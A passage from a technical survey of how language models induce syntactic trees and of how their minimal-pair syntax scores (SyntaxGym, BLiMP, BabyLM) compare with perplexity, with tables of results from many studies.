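|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The distance is highest at "are", which separates the subject from the verb phrase. Within the subject, it is highest at "to", which gives [The keys] and [to [the cabinet]]. Within "on the table", it is highest at "on", so nothing comes before it and the result is [on [the table]]. These brackets all match the reference tree.

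Shen and colleagues reported a perplexity of 62.0 for PRPN on the Penn Treebank, compared with 65.8 for their own two-layer LSTM and 64.4 for a PRPN without the part that calculates distances. On short *Wall Street Journal* sentences, PRPN's trees had an F1 of 70.0, about eight points above the right-branching baseline.

The 2019 ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM) uses the same splitting rule with a different score. An LSTM's forget gates determine how much of its memory it erases at each word. The ON-LSTM arranges its memory in levels, so that erasing a high level also erases everything below it. The model is meant to erase more at the end of a large constituent than at the end of a small one, so the average depth of erasure can serve as the distance. Each of the model's three layers yields its own trees, with F1 scores of 20.0, 47.7 and 36.6 on section 23 of the treebank. Identifying the middle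 layer as the best requires a comparison with labelled trees.

Kim, Rush and colleagues (2019) built trees into the model more directly in *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*. Their model (URNNG) is a syntactic language model, which generates a sentence together with its tree. Its two actions are "shift", which produces the next word, and "reduce", which joins the last two constituents into one. For "the dog barks" the actions are shift, shift, reduce, shift, reduce, which gives [[the dog] barks].

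The probability of a sentence is then a sum over all its possible trees, of which a 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion. Each action depends on all the earlier ones, so there is no shortcut for calculating the sum. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a parser that reads the whole sentence *x* and assigns a probability *q*(*z* | *x*) to each tree *z*. Both networks learn by raising a lower bound on the log probability of the sentence:

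$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x,z) - \log q(z \mid x)\big]$$

The bound is high when the parser favours trees that help the generating model predict the words. F1 is computed on the parser's trees, so the score reflects a network that has seen the whole sentence, while the generating model predicts each word from only the earlier ones. The score also depends on the parser's design. When the researchers tried a parser that builds its tree action by action, it ended up giving every sentence a left-branching tree.

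Their results include models that had to use a fixed kind of tree. They trained on text with punctuation but ignored the punctuation in scoring.

| Model | English perplexity | English F1 | Chinese perplexity | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent model | 93.2 | none | 201.3 | none |
| PRPN, retuned | 96.7 | 41.2 | 216.0 | 36.1 |
| URNNG | 90.6 | 40.7 | 195.7 | 29.1 |
| Same generator, right-branching trees | 93.3 | 34.8 | 203.5 | 20.6 |
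| Same generator, random trees | 113.2 | 17.0 | 209.1 | 17.4 |

The generator with right-branching trees predicts about as well as the plain model because it is essentially the same model. Random trees make prediction much worse. The trees URNNG learned improve prediction slightly, but they resemble right-branching trees (F1 of 68.3) far more than they resemble the linguists' trees.

PRPN and URNNG have nearly the same F1 in English but find different kinds of phrases. URNNG found 76.6 per cent of verb phrases to PRPN's 27.3, and 39.5 per cent of noun phrases to PRPN's 63.9. URNNG also needs punctuation in its training text to beat the right-branching baseline, as Kim and colleagues note in their paper on compound grammars.

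These models are small and slow to train. *Generative Pretrained Structured Transformers* (2024) applied the approach to a corpus of 9 billion tokens. One part of the model reads in both directions and proposes the trees, while another generates sentences with their trees from left to right. The model outperformed a GPT-2 of comparable size on a range of language tasks, and was better than earlier unsupervised syntactic language models at finding trees from left to right. The left-to-right test is stricter than the one for URNNG because the tree cannot depend on later words.

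### Selecting for prediction or for parsing

Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018) tried to replicate PRPN's results in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* and found that its perplexity and F1 came from two different versions of the model. Shen and colleagues had tuned a large version for prediction and a smaller one for parsing. They had also trained the parsing version on the raw text of the test sentences, and used the quality of its trees to decide when to stop training.

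Htut and colleagues trained each version five times, with separate training and test sentences. They stopped training either when prediction stopped improving or when parsing did.

| Version of PRPN | Criterion for stopping | Perplexity (median) | F1 on section 23 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned for prediction | Prediction | 61.4 | 37.4 |
| Tuned for prediction | Parsing | 81.6 | 33.4 |
| Tuned for parsing | Prediction | 112.1 | 26.0 |
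| Tuned for parsing | Parsing | 112.8 | 26.2 |

The version tuned for prediction also produced the better trees. Using parse quality to decide when to stop training ended it after about 13 passes through the data instead of about 65, which raised the model's perplexity by 20 and did not improve its trees. Access to the test sentences also made almost no difference. The replication identified problems with the original experiment's design but supported its main claim, that a model can develop tree structure by learning to predict words.

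However, the version tuned for parsing had an F1 of about 37 or 38 when the researchers trained it on a larger collection of sentences from other genres, even though its perplexity rose to about 800. Much of that rise is due to the larger vocabulary and the change of genre, but better trees clearly do not require a lower perplexity. When trained on the same collection, the version tuned for prediction reached an F1 of 42.8 in its best run, the highest in the study, but its five runs averaged only 35.0, with a standard deviation of 5.4.

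How good an F1 score looks also depends on the baseline. PRPN's 37.4 is well above the 16.5 that Htut and colleagues list for right-branching trees, but Kim and colleagues reprint it beside a right-branching score of 39.5. When they retuned PRPN and scored it under their own protocol, it averaged 47.3, about eight points above that baseline.

### A splitting rule that suits English

PRPN and the ON-LSTM share a rule that always groups the highest-scoring word with everything after it. Dyer and colleagues proved that this rule cannot produce some trees at all. One example is

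[ [some trees] [ [grow branches] leftwards ] ]

The rule separates "some trees" from the rest only if "grow" has the highest score. It then splits "grow" from "branches leftwards", so "grow branches" cannot be a constituent. The rule can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees over five words, and the share of possible trees it can produce falls towards zero as sentences get longer.

The trees it does produce lean to the right. If the scores are in random order, the last few words of a sentence form a constituent twice as often as the same number of words at the beginning. Dyer and colleagues estimated how much this raises F1 in English. Random scores gave an expected F1 of 19.9 on section 23, compared with 18.3 for random trees. On short sentences the figures were 37.5 and 33.7.

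The effect was much larger with scores from a real model. The researchers took an ordinary LSTM, with no special mechanism for trees, and used the sum of its forget gates as the score, which gave an F1 of 47.0. When they changed the rule so that the highest-scoring word ended the left part instead of starting the right part, F1 fell to 33.8. Not all of the 13-point difference is an unfair advantage, because English phrases often begin with a short grammatical word such as "to" or "the", and if the score rises at such words, the changed rule probably cuts on the wrong side of them. But the model was the same both times, so the difference cannot measure what it had learned.

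The standard LSTM's 47.0 also changed how researchers interpreted the ON-LSTM's 47.7. The ordered memory had seemed to explain the trees, but the standard LSTM scored almost as well under the same rule, although it was five points behind on short sentences. Either standard LSTMs already track constituents to some extent, or much of the score comes from the rule. A single F1 on English cannot show which explanation is right.

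### What fifty labelled sentences can do

Most of these systems count as unsupervised because they learn from text without trees, but many of their designers used labelled trees to choose settings or decide when to stop training, often all 1,700 sentences of the treebank's development section. In a 2020 study, Shi and colleagues compared the systems with a supervised parser trained on the same labelled trees. They trained the parser on 50 of 55 labelled sentences, or 10 of 15, and used the other 5 for development.

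| System | No labelled trees | 15 labelled trees | 55 labelled trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| Drozdov and colleagues' autoencoder | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Compound grammar | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| Supervised parser | none | 42.1 | 55.5 |
| Supervised parser with extra steps | none | 53.4 | 61.2 |

The extra steps were to make new training sentences by swapping constituents between labelled sentences, then retrain the parser on its own predictions for unlabelled text. With 55 labelled sentences, the supervised parser beat every unsupervised system even without these steps.

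The comparison settles the matter for anyone who needs an English parser, since labelling 55 sentences takes little work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that language models learn about constituents from text, because the supervised parser learns the treebank's conventions from its labelled sentences, and a model trained on raw text cannot learn them. The supervised parser also started from word representations that a language model had learned from the same newspaper text.

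The ON-LSTM's row is more relevant to what models learn from text. Its F1 rose from 39.0 to 51.5 when the researchers used only 15 labelled trees to select settings. A published score of about 50 for such a model therefore reflects the researchers' use of labelled trees as well as what the model learned by predicting words.

### Good trees and poor predictions

If a model's trees captured the grammar its predictions rely on, F1, perplexity and minimal-pair accuracy should improve together. Kim and colleagues measured all three in their compound grammar paper. A probabilistic context-free grammar assigns probabilities to rules such as "a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase". Their neural grammar sets these probabilities with a neural network, and their compound grammar also lets them vary from sentence to sentence. Both learn from text alone, without being given grammatical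 categories in advance.

The researchers then parsed the training text with each system and used the trees to train a syntactic language model of the same type as URNNG. The minimal pairs come from Marvin and Linzen's test.

| Model | Perplexity | Minimal pairs (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 86.2 | 60.9 | none |
| PRPN | 87.1 | 62.2 | 47.9 |
| ON-LSTM | 87.2 | 61.6 | 50.0 |
| Neural grammar | 252.6 | 49.2 | 52.6 |
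| Compound grammar | 196.3 | 50.7 | 60.1 |
| Syntactic model, PRPN's trees | 95.3 | 60.1 | 47.8 |
| Syntactic model, ON-LSTM's trees | 95.2 | 61.7 | 50.6 |
| Syntactic model, neural grammar's trees | 95.8 | 68.1 | 51.4 |
| Syntactic model, compound grammar's trees | 89.8 | 70.0 | 58.1 |

Among the first five models, the compound grammar produces the best trees, but it predicts words badly and does no better than guessing on minimal pairs. The likely reason is that a context-free grammar expands the subject and the verb phrase separately. Unless its categories encode the subject's number, a plural subject does not make a plural verb more probable, so the grammar can place brackets well without having learned agreement.

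The compound grammar's trees were still useful for training another model. The syntactic model trained on them scored nine points higher than the plain LSTM on minimal pairs and matched a model trained on the treebank's own trees, though its perplexity was slightly worse than the LSTM's. After further training with URNNG's method, it reached 76.1 per cent on the pairs and a perplexity of 83.7, both better than the plain LSTM's results. Its F1, a measure that does not apply to the plain LSTM, was 66.9.

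F1 does not predict how useful a set of trees will be. The models trained on trees from the ON-LSTM and the neural grammar have almost the same F1 (50.6 and 51.4) but score 61.7 and 68.1 per cent on minimal pairs. These comparisons use the best of four runs of each original system, chosen with labelled trees, so the F1 figures are optimistic and differences of a point or two mean little.

### Reading trees from an ordinary model

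Models with built-in trees are rare in practice, so researchers have also looked for trees in ordinary Transformers. One method, from *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?* (2020), compares the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a Transformer computes for neighbouring words in context. It splits the sentence where the vectors differ most, then repeats the step on each part. Because it scores the gaps between words, this method can produce any binary tree and avoids the fault that Dyer and colleagues found. Other methods use attention, the weights with which a Transformer combines information from different words.

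*On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* tests such methods for a bias towards English by comparing BERT and GPT-2 models trained on ordinary English with models trained on the same text with the words of each sentence in reverse order. Reversed English branches to the left but is otherwise as regular as English, so an unbiased method should score about the same on both. The table gives corpus-level F1.

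| Method | Model | English | Reversed English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention within spans | BERT | 27.8 | 29.6 | −1.8 |
| Attention within spans | GPT-2 | 27.9 | 23.5 | +4.4 |
| Distance between neighbours | BERT | 24.9 | 25.2 | −0.3 |
| Distance between neighbours | GPT-2 | 31.1 | 36.3 | −5.2 |
| MART | BERT | 35.8 | 19.5 | +16.3 |
| MART | GPT-2 | 32.4 | 22.0 | +10.4 |
| Right-branching tree | none | 35.8 | 10.4 | +25.4 |

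MART, a splitting algorithm that works from a table of how strongly each word affects every other word, gave the highest English F1. But that score only equals the right-branching baseline and falls by almost half on reversed English. BERT's distances gave a lower F1, but it is almost the same on normal and reversed English and nearly seven points above random trees (18.3), so it is better evidence than MART's score that the model represents constituents. All these scores are lower than those in the original papers, partly because the researchers had the resources to train on only about a million lines of Wikipedia and the treebank's own text.

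*Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (2022) starts from the idea that if a Transformer processed a sentence as a tree, its representation of a constituent would depend little on the words outside it. The method compares a span's representation in the full sentence with the one it gets when attention cannot reach beyond the span, then chooses the binary tree whose spans change least. It needs no labelled trees or extra training, and it also scores how tree-like the model's processing is. Transformers became more tree-like during training on three tasks, and more tree-like models generalised better to new combinations of familiar parts. Unlike methods based on distances between neighbouring words, this one tests a claim about how the model computes, so a low F1 could still be informative if the model's processing follows a different tree from the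 linguists'.

Probes use labelled trees. The best-known one, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, looks for a transformation *B* of the vectors **h** such that

$$\lVert B(\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the tree}$$

The trees are dependency trees, which link each word directly to the word it depends on, so one must convert them before computing bracketing F1. The researchers train *B* on a treebank and leave the language model unchanged. A good score is therefore partly due to the treebank, as with any supervised parser.

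Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformers. Of the 147 that used probes, 85 per cent reported recovering syntactic information, most often from the middle layers. The success rate was much the same for every grammatical phenomenon, although accuracy on minimal pairs varied a lot between phenomena. They take this as a sign that a successful probe does not measure how good a model's syntactic representations are or whether the model uses them. They also suspect that studies with positive results are more likely to be published.

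Phrases that ordinary people pick out for reasons other than parsing can replace some of the linguists' labels. Shi, Malioutov and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Syntax from Naturally-Occurring Bracketings*, trained a parser on top of BERT with such phrases. Answers to questions are usually constituents, as when someone answers "What will someone compromise on?" with "the wage issue". Training on answers for 1,241 sentences gave an F1 of 68.9, even though about 12 per cent of the answers conflicted with the treebank. Training on links in Wikipedia articles, which cover few types of phrase, gave 58.2 at best.

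### Constituency tests

Linguists test whether a group of words is a constituent by changing the sentence, for example by replacing the group with a pronoun, and checking whether the result is still grammatical. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* built a parser from eight such tests, which replace a span, move it, repeat it after "and", or put it in a frame such as "it was … that". RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, was trained to tell 5 million real sentences from corrupted ones and then used to judge whether the altered sentences are grammatical.

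The score of a span is the average of the eight judgments, and the parser chooses the binary tree with the highest total:

$$s(i,j) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{c} g\big(c(i,j)\big) \qquad\qquad t^* = \arg\max_{t} \sum_{(i,j)\in t} s(i,j)$$

Here *c*(*i*, *j*) is the sentence produced by applying test *c* to the words from *i* to *j*, and *g* is the estimated probability that this sentence is grammatical. The individual tests were poor at finding constituents, with F1 scores between 11 and 21. Together they reached 48.2, partly because requiring the chosen spans to fit into one tree ruled out many false positives.

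The researchers then refined the grammaticality model on its own output. They treated the parser's trees as correct and trained the model to accept the constituency tests on spans inside the trees and reject them on other spans. F1 rose to 62.8, averaged over four runs. The refinement used sentences from the test set without their trees, but leaving those sentences out gave the same average. Training a URNNG on the resulting trees raised F1 to 67.9. The remaining errors were consistent with what the constituency tests cover. For example, the parser sometimes grouped "they 're" in "they 're squaring off", since few of the tests pick out verb phrases.

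The parser scored 62.8 without using labelled trees, but it relied on a good deal of linguistic knowledge. People chose the tests because they work for English constituents, and the researchers acknowledge that the parser starts with some knowledge. The score shows that RoBERTa, after training on corrupted sentences, can judge grammaticality well enough for these tests to work, but not that it had a tree of the sentence before anyone applied them.

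### Asking a chat model for the tree

Researchers can ask a chat model to write out a sentence's tree in treebank notation. The answer is ordinary text and may not be a valid tree, so before scoring it they need to check that the brackets balance and that the words are those of the original sentence in the same order. They should also say whether an unusable answer counts as zero or is left out of the average, since leaving it out probably removes the hardest sentences. *Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (2023) compared three ways of writing a tree as a string of symbols, on models that included ChatGPT and GPT-4.

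*Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) found that models often failed to follow the grammar rules implicit in a treebank and so produced invalid structures. When the researchers automatically detected likely errors and gave the model relevant rules and examples, its trees improved substantially without further training. In *Large Linguistic Models* (2025), Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes asked models for linguistic analyses, including syntactic trees. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that reasons step by step before answering, did far better than the others. Newer models have overtaken those in both studies, so the results do not show how well the best models parse now.

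When a model is prompted to write a parse tree, its F1 mainly measures its ability to apply a notation. Chat models are trained on textbooks that explain parse trees, and perhaps on parts of the Penn Treebank itself, so a high score on section 23 may be partly due to memory. Testing on newly written sentences with newly drawn trees would rule that out. Worked examples in the prompt raise the same issue as Shi and colleagues' 55 labelled sentences, because they teach the treebank's conventions. A model may also write a correct tree without using that structure to predict words, or use the structure without being able to write it down, just as its answers about grammaticality can differ from the probabilities it assigns to sentences.

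### Controls

Testing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the F1 comes from the network's design. *On the Branching Bias* includes a version of this check, which replaces what the model had learned with random numbers and builds trees using the unbiased splitting method based on distances. Random vectors gave an F1 of about 18 on English, the same as random trees. Random attention weights that cover only earlier words, as in GPT-2, gave 20.4 on English and 13.2 on reversed English. An untrained model of this type would therefore already seem to lean towards English structure. The equivalent check for a probe is to train it on the vectors of an untrained network.

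Comparing a parser with random trees tests whether it beats chance, while running the splitting algorithm on random scores measures how much the algorithm itself contributes. MART reached 26.1 on English with random scores, eight points more than random trees. If random trees were the only baseline, readers would attribute those eight points to the language model.

The same extraction should also run on a language with a different structure. MART's random scores gave 9.0 on German and 17.1 on reversed German, so the bias that helps in English lowers scores in German. Rankings can also change between languages. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of tuned models, the ON-LSTM scored slightly higher than PRPN in English (48.1 against 47.3) but clearly lower in Chinese (25.4 against 30.4). Reversing a language isolates the effect of branching direction, while a second real language also tests whether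 settings chosen for English still work.

Shi and colleagues suggest using perplexity or the agreement between separate runs to choose the settings and the stopping point without labelled trees. Htut and colleagues' results are encouraging for perplexity, since stopping training based on prediction performance gave trees at least as good as stopping based on parsing performance. Agreement between runs is a weaker guide, since four runs of PRPN agreed more closely (F1 of 82.3) than four runs of the compound grammar (66.8), whose trees were better. Researchers who do use labelled trees can report how many they used and the score of a supervised parser trained on the same trees.

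## Comparing minimal-pair scores with perplexity in models trained on plain text

Perplexity doesn't require test sentences written by linguists, so if it ranked models in the same order as minimal pairs, the pairs would be unnecessary for ranking them. Researchers check whether the rankings agree by computing both measures for the same models. The result depends on whether those models differ in design, size or training text.

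### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers cannot rank word-level models by perplexity if their vocabularies differ, because each model replaces the words it lacks with a placeholder, which is much easier to predict than the words themselves. In an invented example, 50 of the 1,000 words in a test text are rare. Model A's vocabulary lacks them, and it gives the placeholder a probability of 1/20 each time, a surprisal of 4.3 bits. Model B's larger vocabulary includes them, and it predicts each one at a surprisal of 14 bits. Both models average 6 bits on the other 950 words. Model A therefore averages 5.9 bits overall and Model B 6.4, which gives perplexities of 60 and 84. Model B has the higher perplexity even though it predicts the ordinary words equally well and can tell the rare ones apart.

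If the larger vocabulary contains the smaller one, one can convert Model B's probabilities to Model A's vocabulary *V*. Wherever the text has a word *w* outside *V*, Model B's probability for the placeholder is the sum of its probabilities for all the words outside *V*:

$$P_B(\text{placeholder} \mid C) = \sum_{v \notin V} P_B(v \mid C) \;\geq\; P_B(w \mid C)$$

The sum is at least as large as the probability of *w* alone, so the conversion never raises Model B's perplexity. If the model with the larger vocabulary has the lower perplexity before the conversion, it is the better predictor. If it has the higher perplexity, the two figures are not enough to tell which model predicts better. Models that split words into pieces need no placeholder because they can spell any word, but comparing them with word-level models requires their perplexity per word.

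The models also need the same test text, since a newspaper test favours a model trained on newspapers. They need the same training text too, because more text usually improves both measures. A group of models trained on very different amounts of text will therefore show a link between perplexity and syntactic scores, even if the two are unrelated among models trained on the same amount. As with any comparison of minimal-pair scores, each design needs several copies trained from different random seeds.

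### Twenty combinations of design and data

The 2020 study by Hu, Gauthier and colleagues met most of these conditions. They made four training sets from *Wall Street Journal* articles of 1987 to 1989, with about 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens, each contained in the next. On each set they trained an LSTM, an ON-LSTM, a GPT-2, a 5-gram baseline and a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), the supervised relative of URNNG. The RNNG learned from the same sentences with parse trees added by an automatic parser, and it serves here as the tree-trained comparison. They then measured each model's SG score on the 34 SyntaxGym suites and its perplexity on one held-out test set. The table gives the average perplexities.

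| Training tokens | LSTM | ON-LSTM | RNNG | GPT-2 | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 98.19 | 71.76 | 122.46 | 529.90 | 240.21 |
| 5 million | 65.52 | 54.00 | 86.72 | 183.10 | 158.60 |
| 14 million | 59.05 | 56.37 | 71.12 | 37.04 | 125.58 |
| 42 million | 57.09 | 56.38 | 69.57 | 32.14 | 106.09 |

Each model's vocabulary contained every word that occurred at least twice in its training set, so the vocabulary grew from 24,000 words on the smallest set to 170,000 on the largest. The word-level models' perplexities are comparable within a row. Only the one-way rule applies between rows, so the ON-LSTM's rise from 54.00 to 56.38 does not show that more data made the model worse.

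On the largest training set, the LSTM has a perplexity of 57.09 and the RNNG 69.57, a difference of about 0.29 bits per word in the LSTM's favour. The RNNG nevertheless has the higher SG score. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models for Human Real-Time Comprehension*, reuse these results and point out that the best LSTM scored lower than the worst RNNG. An RNNG trained on 1 million tokens, with a perplexity of 122, therefore did better on the syntactic tests than an LSTM trained on 42 million. The RNNG's perplexity may be slightly too high, because the program that calculates its surprisals sums the probabilities of only the most promising parse trees for each sentence. Correcting this could narrow the perplexity gap, but it would not change the LSTM's poor syntactic scores.

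The 5-gram models never rose appreciably above chance on the suites, as intended. Among the neural models other than GPT-2, perplexity and SG score had no simple relationship, especially among models trained on the same amount of text. The best model, a ready-made GPT-2-XL, scored more than twice as high as the worst neural model, an LSTM.

For GPT-2, the two measures agree. Trained on the two smaller sets, it had the worst perplexity and the worst SG scores of the neural models, and on the two larger sets it had the best of both. The GPT-2 models trained on 14 and 42 million tokens matched the SG score of OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on over a hundred times as much text. The researchers took this as a sign that extra data brings diminishing returns for syntax.

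However, the small GPT-2 models used information from outside their training data. They split words into pieces using the original GPT-2's list, which OpenAI had derived from a much larger collection of text. When the researchers retrained GPT-2 on the same two sets with whole words instead, its perplexities were still good, but its SG scores fell sharply. They call this work preliminary, but it is one of the study's clearest signs of a dissociation between perplexity and SG score, because the design and the training sentences stayed the same and only the units changed. Splitting words may help because pieces such as a plural or verb ending occur in thousands of words, so a model can learn about them from many more examples. The poor results on the smaller sets may also have little to do with the design, since these GPT-2 models had 124 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and as few as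 1 million tokens to learn from.

### Does design matter more than data?

The study's best-known conclusion is that a model's design affects syntactic generalisation more than the amount of training data does. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a model's accuracy on each suite from the model's design and the logarithm of the number of training words. Both factors had a significant effect. The researchers then removed each factor in turn and compared the resulting regressions using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which balances closeness of fit against the number of parameters. A lower AIC is better. It was −581 without data size and −574 without design, so removing design worsened the regression more.

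An AIC difference of 7 is enough to prefer one regression to the other, but it is weak evidence for a general rule. AIC compares how well the regressions fit, not how much each factor changes accuracy. The result also depends on which values the researchers chose to compare. The amount of training data varied by a factor of 42, which is small compared with the range in use today, and the architectures ranged from a 5-gram model to a Transformer. The pattern held when the researchers left out the 5-gram models, GPT-2 or both, so the borrowed word pieces alone cannot explain it.

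The effect of design also varied between types of test, and here the statistical evidence was stronger (an AIC of −654 without the data-size factor and −623 without design). More data helped mainly with agreement, on which the models trained on 1 million tokens did badly. Design made little difference to licensing, which was tested with words like "ever" and "herself". Most of the models trained for the study did poorly on these tests, as did two larger ready-made LSTMs, trained on 90 million and 800 million tokens. Only the original GPT-2 and GPT-2-XL did well on every group of tests.

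Model design also affected how much accuracy changed when sentences contained extra words. For five suites, the researchers wrote versions with material before the critical region that was irrelevant to the rule being tested, such as "after coming in from the rain" in "What he did after coming in from the rain was eat a hot meal". The RNNG's accuracy was more stable than the ON-LSTM's, and GPT-2-XL scored near the maximum with or without the extra words.

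### Larger models

The 2020 study trained models on at most 42 million tokens, while current models train on trillions. Graichen and colleagues give the widest view of models between these sizes in a review of work up to July 2025, which includes BLiMP scores from 25 papers. Larger models and models trained on more data generally scored higher, and a model that did well on one phenomenon usually did well on the others. Since greater size and more data also lower perplexity, BLiMP scores and perplexity improve together over a wide enough range of models.

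The improvement varies across grammatical phenomena. Median scores were above 85 per cent in every agreement category, but below 75 per cent for binding, verbs and their arguments, polarity items, quantifiers, islands, and control and raising (which determine the understood subject of a verb such as "leave" in "Kim wants to leave"). Graichen and colleagues describe the harder group as phenomena where syntax and meaning interact. The best models reached or exceeded human accuracy in 7 of 11 categories. Ellipsis also involves meaning, but several models matched people on it, probably because BLiMP covers only a few easy cases.

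The review cannot directly compare these scores with perplexity because 58 per cent of its data points across all topics come from BERT and its variants, which have no perplexity comparable with a left-to-right model's. These models also tended to score higher on BLiMP than left-to-right models.

Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, tested 23 open left-to-right models with 135 million to 32 billion parameters. They did not report perplexity, but they included LAMBADA, a demanding test of next-word prediction in which the model predicts the last word of a story passage. People can guess that word from the whole passage but not from the final sentence alone. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two model families from 2024 and early 2025.

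| Model | Parameters (billions) | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1.5 | 82.2 | 56.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 7.3 | 81.8 | 68.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 13.7 | 81.0 | 70.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 32.2 | 81.2 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 | 81.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 82.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.1 | 72.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7.6 | 82.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32.8 | 82.9 | 70.0 |

In both families, word prediction improves greatly with size while BLiMP accuracy hardly changes. The smallest model in the study, with 135 million parameters, already scored 79.1 per cent on BLiMP, and GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent in the original BLiMP paper. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is an outlier, with a BLiMP score about ten points below those of the smaller models in its family but a LAMBADA score in line with its size. The benchmark has 67,000 pairs, so a drop that large is unlikely to be chance.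 Two Yi-1.5 models also scored well below far smaller models, at about 70 per cent.

The scores may be flat because the models learn most of what BLiMP tests at a small size, or because odd content or doubtful labels decide the outcome of the remaining pairs. Individual people agreed with the labels only 88.6 per cent of the time, which lends some weight to the second explanation. In either case, a strong correlation between perplexity and BLiMP across all sizes would come mostly from the small models and would not help anyone choose between two large ones.

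Beauchemin and colleagues tested 77 open models on their Quebec French pairs and found a similar curve. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, then levelled off at around 10 billion parameters, between 85 and 90 per cent and just below the human score. Among models with fewer than a billion parameters, accuracy varied widely at the same size, which suggests that design and training data matter more for small models. Models that specialise in French had no clear advantage over general models of similar size.

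Some rules were easy at every size. BLOOM with 1.7 billion parameters passed all 100 pairs on the verb endings "-é" and "-er", compared with 93 per cent for people. Prepositions without an object remained hard. Qwen2.5 passed 42.9 per cent of these pairs with 7 billion parameters, 33.3 per cent with 14 billion and 60.3 per cent with 72 billion, compared with 84.1 per cent for people. Word meaning was the other consistent weakness. Beauchemin and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to a reliance on surface patterns, but the preposition scores are weak evidence for this because there are only 63 such pairs and native speakers agreed little about them. A model that has learned how people write may well prefer a form that the official guide rejects.

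### Learning from 100 million words

BabyLM is an annual competition, begun in 2023, to train the best model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report on 32 models in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. Some models limited to 100 million words were comparable with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, all of them scored below both the Llama model and people.

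This is further evidence that syntactic scores depend on more than the amount of text, as the RNNG results suggested in 2020. The best approaches changed the model's design or training objective, while the amount of computation had little to do with the average score in the two text-only categories. However, the result cannot show that syntactic scores vary independently of perplexity, because the competition does not rank models by perplexity and many entries are trained wholly or partly to fill in blanks.

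BabyLM's organisers present the competition partly as a way to study how children learn language, but the evidence for that use is mixed. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* concludes that models trained on child-like text generally remain below human level on syntactic benchmarks, and that making the text more realistic has inconsistent effects. Most of the models it covers are also trained on the same text three to ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. The 2025 winner on linguistic and other language tasks in the 10-million-word category used no child-directed speech. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces the fourth competition, which adds a category for English, Dutch and Chinese.

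### When only the training text differs

If models have the same architecture, size, subword vocabulary and amount of training text, any remaining difference between them comes from the content of the text and from chance. Kunz (2026) came close to this situation in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*. She trained small Transformers with 125 million parameters on English text that Gemma 3 27B had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on text originally in English. All the models used the same subword vocabulary, and she trained each on 100 megabytes of text and, where there was enough, on 1 gigabyte.

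The table gives perplexity per token on ordinary English web text and accuracy on BLiMP in per cent, for some of the models.

| Source of the training text | Perplexity, 100 MB | BLiMP, 100 MB | Perplexity, 1 GB | BLiMP, 1 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 29.06 | 67.1 | 15.25 | 75.4 |
| Swedish | 38.22 | 67.7 | 20.96 | 74.4 |
| Estonian | 41.98 | 64.0 | 22.33 | 72.3 |
| Tamil | 46.80 | 67.5 | 25.19 | 73.5 |
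| Javanese | 46.95 | 65.3 | 24.68 | 69.0 |
| Northern Sámi | 65.10 | 67.3 | none | none |

With 100 megabytes of text, the model trained on translations from Northern Sámi has more than twice the perplexity of the model trained on original English but the same BLiMP score. With a gigabyte, the models trained on translations from Tamil and Javanese have similar perplexities but differ by 4.5 points on BLiMP. Across the 19 languages with a full gigabyte of translated text, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.33. Lower perplexity goes with slightly higher BLiMP scores but accounts for only about a tenth of their variation.

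The two measures also depended on different features of the text. Perplexity was lower for languages that Gemma translated well, and its correlation with a standard measure of translation quality was between −0.80 and −0.86, depending on the test text and the amount of training data. BLiMP accuracy had no clear link with translation quality, but at a gigabyte of training data it was higher for source languages whose syntax resembles that of English (a correlation of 0.61). Plausibly, a poor translation distorts the choice of words throughout a text, while a source language with a very different structure affects how the English sentences are built.

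The link with similarity to English is less secure than it appears from the correlation of 0.61. When Kunz compared rankings instead of scores, the correlation was only 0.32, so a few languages may account for much of the higher figure. At 100 megabytes there was no link. The translated texts also differed in subject matter, and Kunz did not separate the effect of subject matter from that of the source language. These limits cast more doubt on the explanation than on the dissociation, which is visible directly in the scores.

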